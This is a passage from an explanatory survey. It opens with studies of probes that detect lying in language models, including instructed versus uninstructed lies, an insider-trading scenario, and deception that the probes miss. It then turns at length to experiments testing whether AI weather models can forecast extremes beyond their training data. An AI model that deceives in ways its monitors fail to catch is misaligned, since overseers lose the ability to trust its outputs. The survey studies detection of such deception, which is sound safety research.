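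Each way around these problems has its own limitation. Researchers can look for false statements that contradict the model's beliefs, which is easier than showing an intent to deceive, but they still have to establish what those beliefs are. They can train a false belief into a model, but then they have to check that the training worked. Cases from real use are more natural, but each has more competing explanations.

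Labels based on the model's written reasoning are convincing when the model states a plan to deceive. But this method labels all deception without such a statement as honest, so a probe could pass the test by detecting only deception that models write down.

Many researchers therefore train detectors on staged deception and hope the detectors transfer, and some evidence is encouraging. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested them in scenarios such as insider trading, where nobody had told the model to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) describes this as successful generalisation. Smith and colleagues object that the trading scenario also gives the model a character to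 play, so its deception there may also be role-play.

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a detector on pairs of truthful and deceptive answers, then measured how often it gave the deceptive answer in a new pair the higher score. It was almost always right when the models had been instructed to lie, but when they lied without being asked, its accuracy was at or near the 50% expected from guessing, for two sizes of Llama model and two kinds of training data.

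The sample of uninstructed lies was small, and some of the labels are doubtful. In one example, an AI supposedly conceals from a religious leader that explosives passed through its checkpoint. The answer labelled deceptive praises the system's safety record but then reveals the explosives. The detector gave this answer and the truthful one the same low score. It may have failed to detect deception, or the two answers may be similar enough to merit the same score. Smith and colleagues describe this difficulty in interpreting a detector's poor results when the labels are ambiguous.

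Transfer between staged datasets worked better, but it caused many more false alarms than testing on data from the training source. When the training and test data came from the same source, detectors for all but the smallest models caught 90% of lies and wrongly flagged less than 3% of truthful answers. At the same detection rate, detectors trained on MASK and tested on the other dataset wrongly flagged more than 30% of truthful answers for the Qwen models, but fewer for Llama. If one answer in 1,000 were deceptive, a 30% false-alarm rate would mean about 333 false alarms for each lie caught, compared with 33 at 3%.

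Training data seems to matter more than a probe's design. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier probes of the same simple type that differed mainly in their training examples. A probe trained on plain factual statements, not formatted as a conversation, could perform poorly when the model was chatting.

Smith and colleagues object that nobody can yet test whether detectors transfer to strategic deception, though they do not claim that transfer will fail. They argue that a developer would want such a test before delaying a release because of a detector's warning. The absence of a warning is just as hard to interpret, since an honest model and a deceptive one that the detector misses would produce the same result.

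## Experiments on predicting events worse than any in the training data

Weather forecasting is a good way to test whether a model can predict events worse than any in its training data. Researchers have decades of storm records, so they can remove the strongest storms, train a model on the rest and test it on the ones they removed. They can also check every forecast within days, including forecasts of extreme weather that never came. They can do neither with reactor accidents, because there are too few to withhold and nobody knows how close the uneventful days came to disaster.

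Most AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then use that prediction as the starting point for the next one. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reports that these models now match or beat physics-based forecasts on most headline scores, which are averages over mostly ordinary weather.

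### Removing the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the AI model FourCastNet on different selections from ERA5. Tropical cyclones are rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger ones have lower central pressure. For one version, the researchers removed every moment when the pressure anywhere in the tropics was below 988 hPa, which roughly corresponds to removing storms of Category 3 or above.

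Removing the strong storms took away a quarter of the training data, which alone might make a model do worse. The control version therefore lacked a random quarter of the data but kept all the strong storms. Each version was trained five times from different random starting points, then tested on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Training data | Forecasts for Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
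| Complete | Strong storms, but somewhat too weak |
| Random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About the same |
| Strong storms removed everywhere | Pressure barely below 980 hPa, when the real storms were below 970 |
| Strong storms removed from one ocean basin | Every storm in that basin intensified, many to well below 970 hPa |

The third version, trained without strong storms, failed to predict the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Lee in 2023, when the storm's winds sped up by 140 km/h in a day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from each of the first two versions had Lee reaching Category 5, though about a day late. All of the third version's forecasts had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering to a moderate strength.

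When the forecast started from a tropical storm with a pressure already below 988 hPa, stronger than any in the training data, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down.

Ordinary tests did not reveal this. The version trained without strong storms was as good as the others at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones.

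This version's training data included pressures below 988 hPa, because storms outside the tropics often reach them. But those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get it from heat released by condensing moisture. Wind speed also rises much more consistently with falling pressure in the tropics. Learning how a deep low behaves over the North Atlantic in winter therefore teaches a model little about a Category 5 hurricane.

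Training on strong storms from another tropical ocean helped much more. The version trained without strong storms from the western Pacific forecast 3 of the 13 test storms there about as well as the version trained on the complete data. It did worse on the other 10, possibly because it had fewer strong storms to learn from.

The experiment tested one fairly old model on one kind of extreme. It also tested a large jump, from storms of Category 2 at most in training to Category 5, so a model might still make accurate predictions over a smaller one.

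### New to a region or new to the world

In April 2024, a storm dropped 60 mm of rain on the area around Dubai in twelve hours. The highest twelve-hour total for that area in ERA5 between 1979 and 2020 was 33 mm. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, still predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, give another explanation for this apparent extrapolation. They call an event a *regional gray swan* if it is unprecedented where it happens but the training data contain similar events elsewhere that were at least as strong. A *global gray swan* is stronger than any similar event anywhere in the data. The Dubai storm was a regional gray swan, since similar storms had brought as much as 126 mm to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere.

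To find out whether GraphCast had learned from those storms, the researchers capped rainfall in the training data at 30 mm per twelve hours everywhere except around Dubai, then briefly retrained the model. Its rainfall forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, although it still predicted the winds and pressure correctly and its accuracy for global weather hardly changed.

This is good evidence that GraphCast used distant storms, but weaker evidence that it could not have extrapolated without them. The capped data contained storms with the right winds and moisture but the wrong rainfall, which would train any model to predict no more than 30 mm. Removing the storms altogether, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been a better test of extrapolation because it would have withheld the extreme examples without adding false ones.

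A model trained on extreme events can also fail to predict later ones. The five strongest comparable storms of 2020 to 2023 each brought more than 90 mm of rain, but GraphCast's five-day forecasts for them peaked at 30 to 60 mm. This is partly because AI models tend to smooth out small features, especially in longer-range forecasts. FuXi, another AI model, predicted about 25 mm for Dubai five days ahead but 44 mm one day ahead. The rain was equally unprecedented in both cases, so its novelty can't explain the difference.

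### Records in heat, cold and wind

Results from individual storms can be misleading, so *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts of every local record over land, except in Antarctica. A record was any value beyond those in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. The year 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can produce thousands of them.

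They compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the most detailed physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models were mostly more accurate over all days, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity, and the error grew almost linearly with the margin by which the old record was broken. Results for 2018 were similar.

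Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation, as if their predictions were capped near the most extreme value in the training data. They attributed this to the models' lack of physical equations, which still hold when an event breaks the record.

The conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Dubai result. A heat record in one place is often an ordinary temperature somewhere else, so many of these records must have been new only to their region. Two features of the comparison offer other explanations for its findings, at least for temperature.

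### Why an ideal forecast falls short on extremes

GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi each give a single prediction, and their training rewards them for predicting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose a day's temperature differs from normal by the sum of two independent parts, one predictable and one not, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3°C. A forecast that matches the average perfectly gives the predictable part exactly and treats the other as zero.

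On days that were 12°C warmer than normal, each of the two parts contributed 6°C on average, because they vary equally. The ideal forecast for those days therefore averaged only 6°C above normal. For days that were 16°C warmer, it averaged 8°C. The shortfall grows in proportion to the size of the extreme, even though the forecast has no upper limit.

The shares depend on these assumptions, but the direction of the error does not. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, prove this for any distribution. If μ is the ideal average forecast, Z the outcome and u a threshold that the outcome may or may not exceed, then

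μ − (average of Z when Z > u) < 0

The forecast averages over high and low outcomes, but the selection keeps only the high ones, so the forecast is too low on average for the selected cases. Raising the threshold removes more of the lower outcomes, so the shortfall grows or stays the same.

Scoring only the extremes also rewards bad forecasts. In the example, a forecaster who doubled every predicted deviation would be right on average about the days that were 12°C warmer, but the mean squared error over all days would rise from 9 to 18. Forecasters who know they will be judged only on disasters have a reason to exaggerate, a problem known as the *forecaster's dilemma*.

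Selection does not fully explain the results for records. Temperature two days ahead is much easier to predict than in the example, and if the unpredictable part made up a tenth of the variance, the ideal forecast would miss only a tenth of the deviation. HRES was also tested on the same selected days. It simulates one possible future instead of predicting an average, but in the example, single simulated futures for the selected days would also average 6°C above normal, with more scatter.

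Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and tried to avoid it by selecting cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. HRES still did better in these cases.

### Which data count as the truth

Nobody measures the temperature everywhere, so researchers check forecasts against a reconstruction such as ERA5 or against the starting conditions of HRES's own forecasts. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed common practice and scored the AI models against ERA5 but HRES against its own starting conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the test for 2020 on a coarser grid and varied only the data they scored forecasts against. The table gives the typical error, in °C, of forecasts made two days ahead for heat records, as identified in ERA5.

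| Forecast | Error against ERA5 | Error against HRES's data |
|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 |

Both columns use the same forecasts and the same selected records, but HRES ranks last in one and first in the other. Scoring each forecast against its own reference gives HRES 0.87 and the AI models 1.42 to 1.48, which makes HRES look much better. Cold records showed the same reversal.

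The two datasets differ on which records occurred. On this grid, ERA5 has 7,754 heat records for 2020 and HRES's data have 4,102, but only 2,548 are in both.

For wind, HRES had the smallest error on observed records whichever dataset defined the truth, so the evidence that these AI models have a real weakness is considerably stronger for wind than for heat or cold. There is still some evidence of a weakness for temperature. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of GraphCast adapted to HRES's data, scored both forecasts against those data, and again found HRES more accurate.

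### Forecasts that give a range of outcomes

An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts that shows a range of outcomes and how likely each is. In October 2026 two research groups replied to the earlier findings by comparing AI ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. This is a fairer test than testing a single forecast, because an ensemble can assign a 20% chance to a new record even when the average of its forecasts is well below the old one.

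The evaluation also needs a score that includes the days without records. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the predicted probability of a record and o is 1 if a record happened and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose 10 days out of 1,000 set a record.

| Forecast | Score on the 10 records | Score on all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100% every day | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0% every day | 1 | 0.010 |
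| 40% on 20 days, including 8 of the records, and 0% otherwise | 0.49 | 0.007 |

A forecast that always raises the alarm gets a perfect score if it is tested only on the record-breaking events. Across all days, it is by far the worst of the three forecasts, and the only useful one ranks first.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on 2022 weather, using ERA5 data since 1979 to define records. They used the Brier score and a second score that also measures how far the temperature or wind went beyond the record. The table shows how much better the four did than ECMWF's ensemble on the second score. A "deep" record beats the old one by more than two standard deviations of the yearly extremes for that place and month.

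| Type of record | All records, 2 days ahead | Deep records, 2 days ahead | All records, 10 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% | 55–62% | 2–10% |
| Cold | 34–41% | 20–42% | 9–17% |

For wind, three of the systems were 16% to 19% better than ECMWF's ensemble two days ahead, while the fourth, a small version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, two of those three were about 5% worse than the ensemble on deep wind records, and only the third kept its lead throughout.

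The AI systems' large gains on deep heat records came mainly from raising fewer false alarms, so they are weaker evidence of skill at predicting disasters than they seem. Only 28 such cases occurred, counting each place and time separately, and ECMWF's ensemble had predicted about eight times as many. Raising fewer false alarms is a real improvement, but part of the gain may reflect a mismatch between ECMWF's ensemble and the ERA5 data that defined the records.

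Deep cold records are better evidence, with 203 cases. All four AI systems improved on the cases where a record was actually broken. On those cases, the average error score of one system, Google's WeatherNext 2, was about half that of ECMWF's ensemble.

The other reply, *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026), compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with ECMWF's ensemble on heat in 2022. Three days ahead, the two AI models' Brier scores for records were 24% and 21% better than those of ECMWF's ensemble. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles.

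Much of that difference came from errors that are easy to correct. When Wessel and colleagues adjusted ECMWF's ensemble using its past errors, the share of records it missed entirely fell to between 9% and 16%. But its Brier score improved by only 14%, so the AI ensembles still gave better probabilities overall.

These results also depend on the reference data. They use HRES's data, to which both AI systems had been adapted, and the ranking was mixed when the reference was ERA5. Wessel and colleagues therefore also checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. At the stations, the AI ensembles' Brier scores for records were 7% to 19% better than those of ECMWF's ensemble, but the AI ensembles still missed about half of the records entirely, while ECMWF's missed more than 60%.

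Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 journal articles and concluded that physics-based models still do better on record-breaking events. Their formal review did not cover preprints, so it left out both replies. For heat and cold, the replies are the better guide to current systems because they test full ensembles and count false alarms. But they cover only one year of local records, many of which had precedents elsewhere, so they do not contradict the cyclone experiment. Wessel and colleagues state that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation.

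### The heatwave beyond the upper limit

Weather forecasts start from today's atmosphere. Someone designing a bridge or a power grid needs to know what could happen over the next century, and usually fits a curve to the tail of past measurements. In extreme value theory, a common formula for the level that is exceeded on average once in T years is

z(T) = u + (σ/ξ) × [(λT)^ξ − 1]

where u is a high threshold, λ is how often per year the measurements exceed it, σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, (λT)^ξ shrinks towards zero as T grows, so z(T) can never rise above u − σ/ξ. The fitted curve then implies an upper limit that no event can exceed.

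In June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada reached temperatures above the upper limit implied by fits to earlier data, which meant they had zero probability under those fits.

The limit is very sensitive to ξ, which cannot be estimated well from a few decades of data. Suppose u is 35°C and σ is 2°C. If ξ is −0.4, the limit is 40°C, but if ξ is −0.25, it is 43°C. Two curves like these can look almost the same over the observed range, even though only the second allows 42°C. Even a perfect fit to ordinary hot days can fail if the worst heat occurs only under a combination of conditions that those days lacked.

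Tails without an upper limit, such as the Gumbel tail in the forecasts for language models, avoid this mistake, but estimates based on them can still be very uncertain. Sun and colleagues estimated that rain as heavy as Dubai's in 2024 comes about once in 154 years, with a 90% interval from 38 to 140,000 years. That interval accounts for the shortage of data but not for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

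One new disaster can also change an estimate substantially. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (Tsao, Chaney and colleagues, 2026) reports that including Hurricane Harvey raised the official estimate of Houston's once-in-a-century daily rainfall by more than three inches. Engineers who had used the old estimate could not have detected the error from the data available to them.

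### When extrapolation worked

AI models did best when the training data contained equally strong events driven by the same physics, even if those events happened on another continent. They failed most clearly in the cyclone experiment, where no such events remained in the training data.

Results from better models have not settled whether this failure is general, because developers normally train these models on all the storms they have. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted cyclone positions better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, though its peak winds were still too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* introduces a model trained partly on a database of historical cyclones. Its forecasts of path and intensity are as accurate as those leading operational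 models make a day or more later. AI models therefore need not underestimate winds, but neither result shows how well they would predict strong storms if trained without any.

Tsao and colleagues did withhold extremes, and their result was more encouraging. Their model, StormGen, generates the rest of a storm's rainfall from its first few hours. They removed the 96 storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Harvey, from the training data. StormGen then generated 32 versions of each. For a typical withheld storm, about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and peak intensity. This share did not systematically decline for worse storms.

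However, StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet. The researchers prompted it to produce an extreme storm, though they did not specify how long or intense the real one had been. It could therefore depict storms beyond its training data on request, but the test does not show whether it could predict which ordinary-looking showers would become such storms. The withheld storms were also defined by their combination of length and intensity, so the training data may have included storms as long as a withheld one and others as intense, but none that were both.

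### Building a similar test elsewhere

The same design could test a driving model that predicts crashes. Researchers would choose a cutoff impact speed, such as 50 km/h, before looking at any results, and remove every faster crash from the training data. They would also have to remove other footage of the same crashes. Sun and colleagues similarly removed the moments just before each strong storm as well as the storm itself.

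A single model trained this way would be hard to interpret, so the test needs comparisons:

- A model trained without an equal amount of ordinary footage shows whether any loss of accuracy comes from having less data.
- A model trained without fast crashes in one country only shows whether it can learn about them from other countries.
- Models trained with boundaries at 30, 40 and 50 km/h show how quickly errors grow with distance from the training data.

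Researchers should test every model on both crashes and dangerous situations that ended safely. Otherwise, a model that always predicts a crash will score highest. Where possible, they should also check the results against measurements not used in training, such as data from the cars' own sensors.

The hardest requirement is to start from an untrained model. Sun and colleagues could not adapt an existing FourCastNet because it had already been trained on the storms they wanted to withhold. Training their 25 models took about 700 GPU-days in total. A driving model built on a general video generator may already have been trained on thousands of fast crashes, even if crashes are removed from its later training data. Tests of safety classifiers on withheld topics have the same problem, since the underlying language models were probably trained on text about those topics.

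When there are too few disasters to hold some out of the training data, Sun and colleagues suggest treating a physics-based simulator as the truth. Researchers can train a model on a short part of a long simulation and compare the extremes it produces with those in the full run. Lancelin and colleagues did something similar with simulated heat waves.
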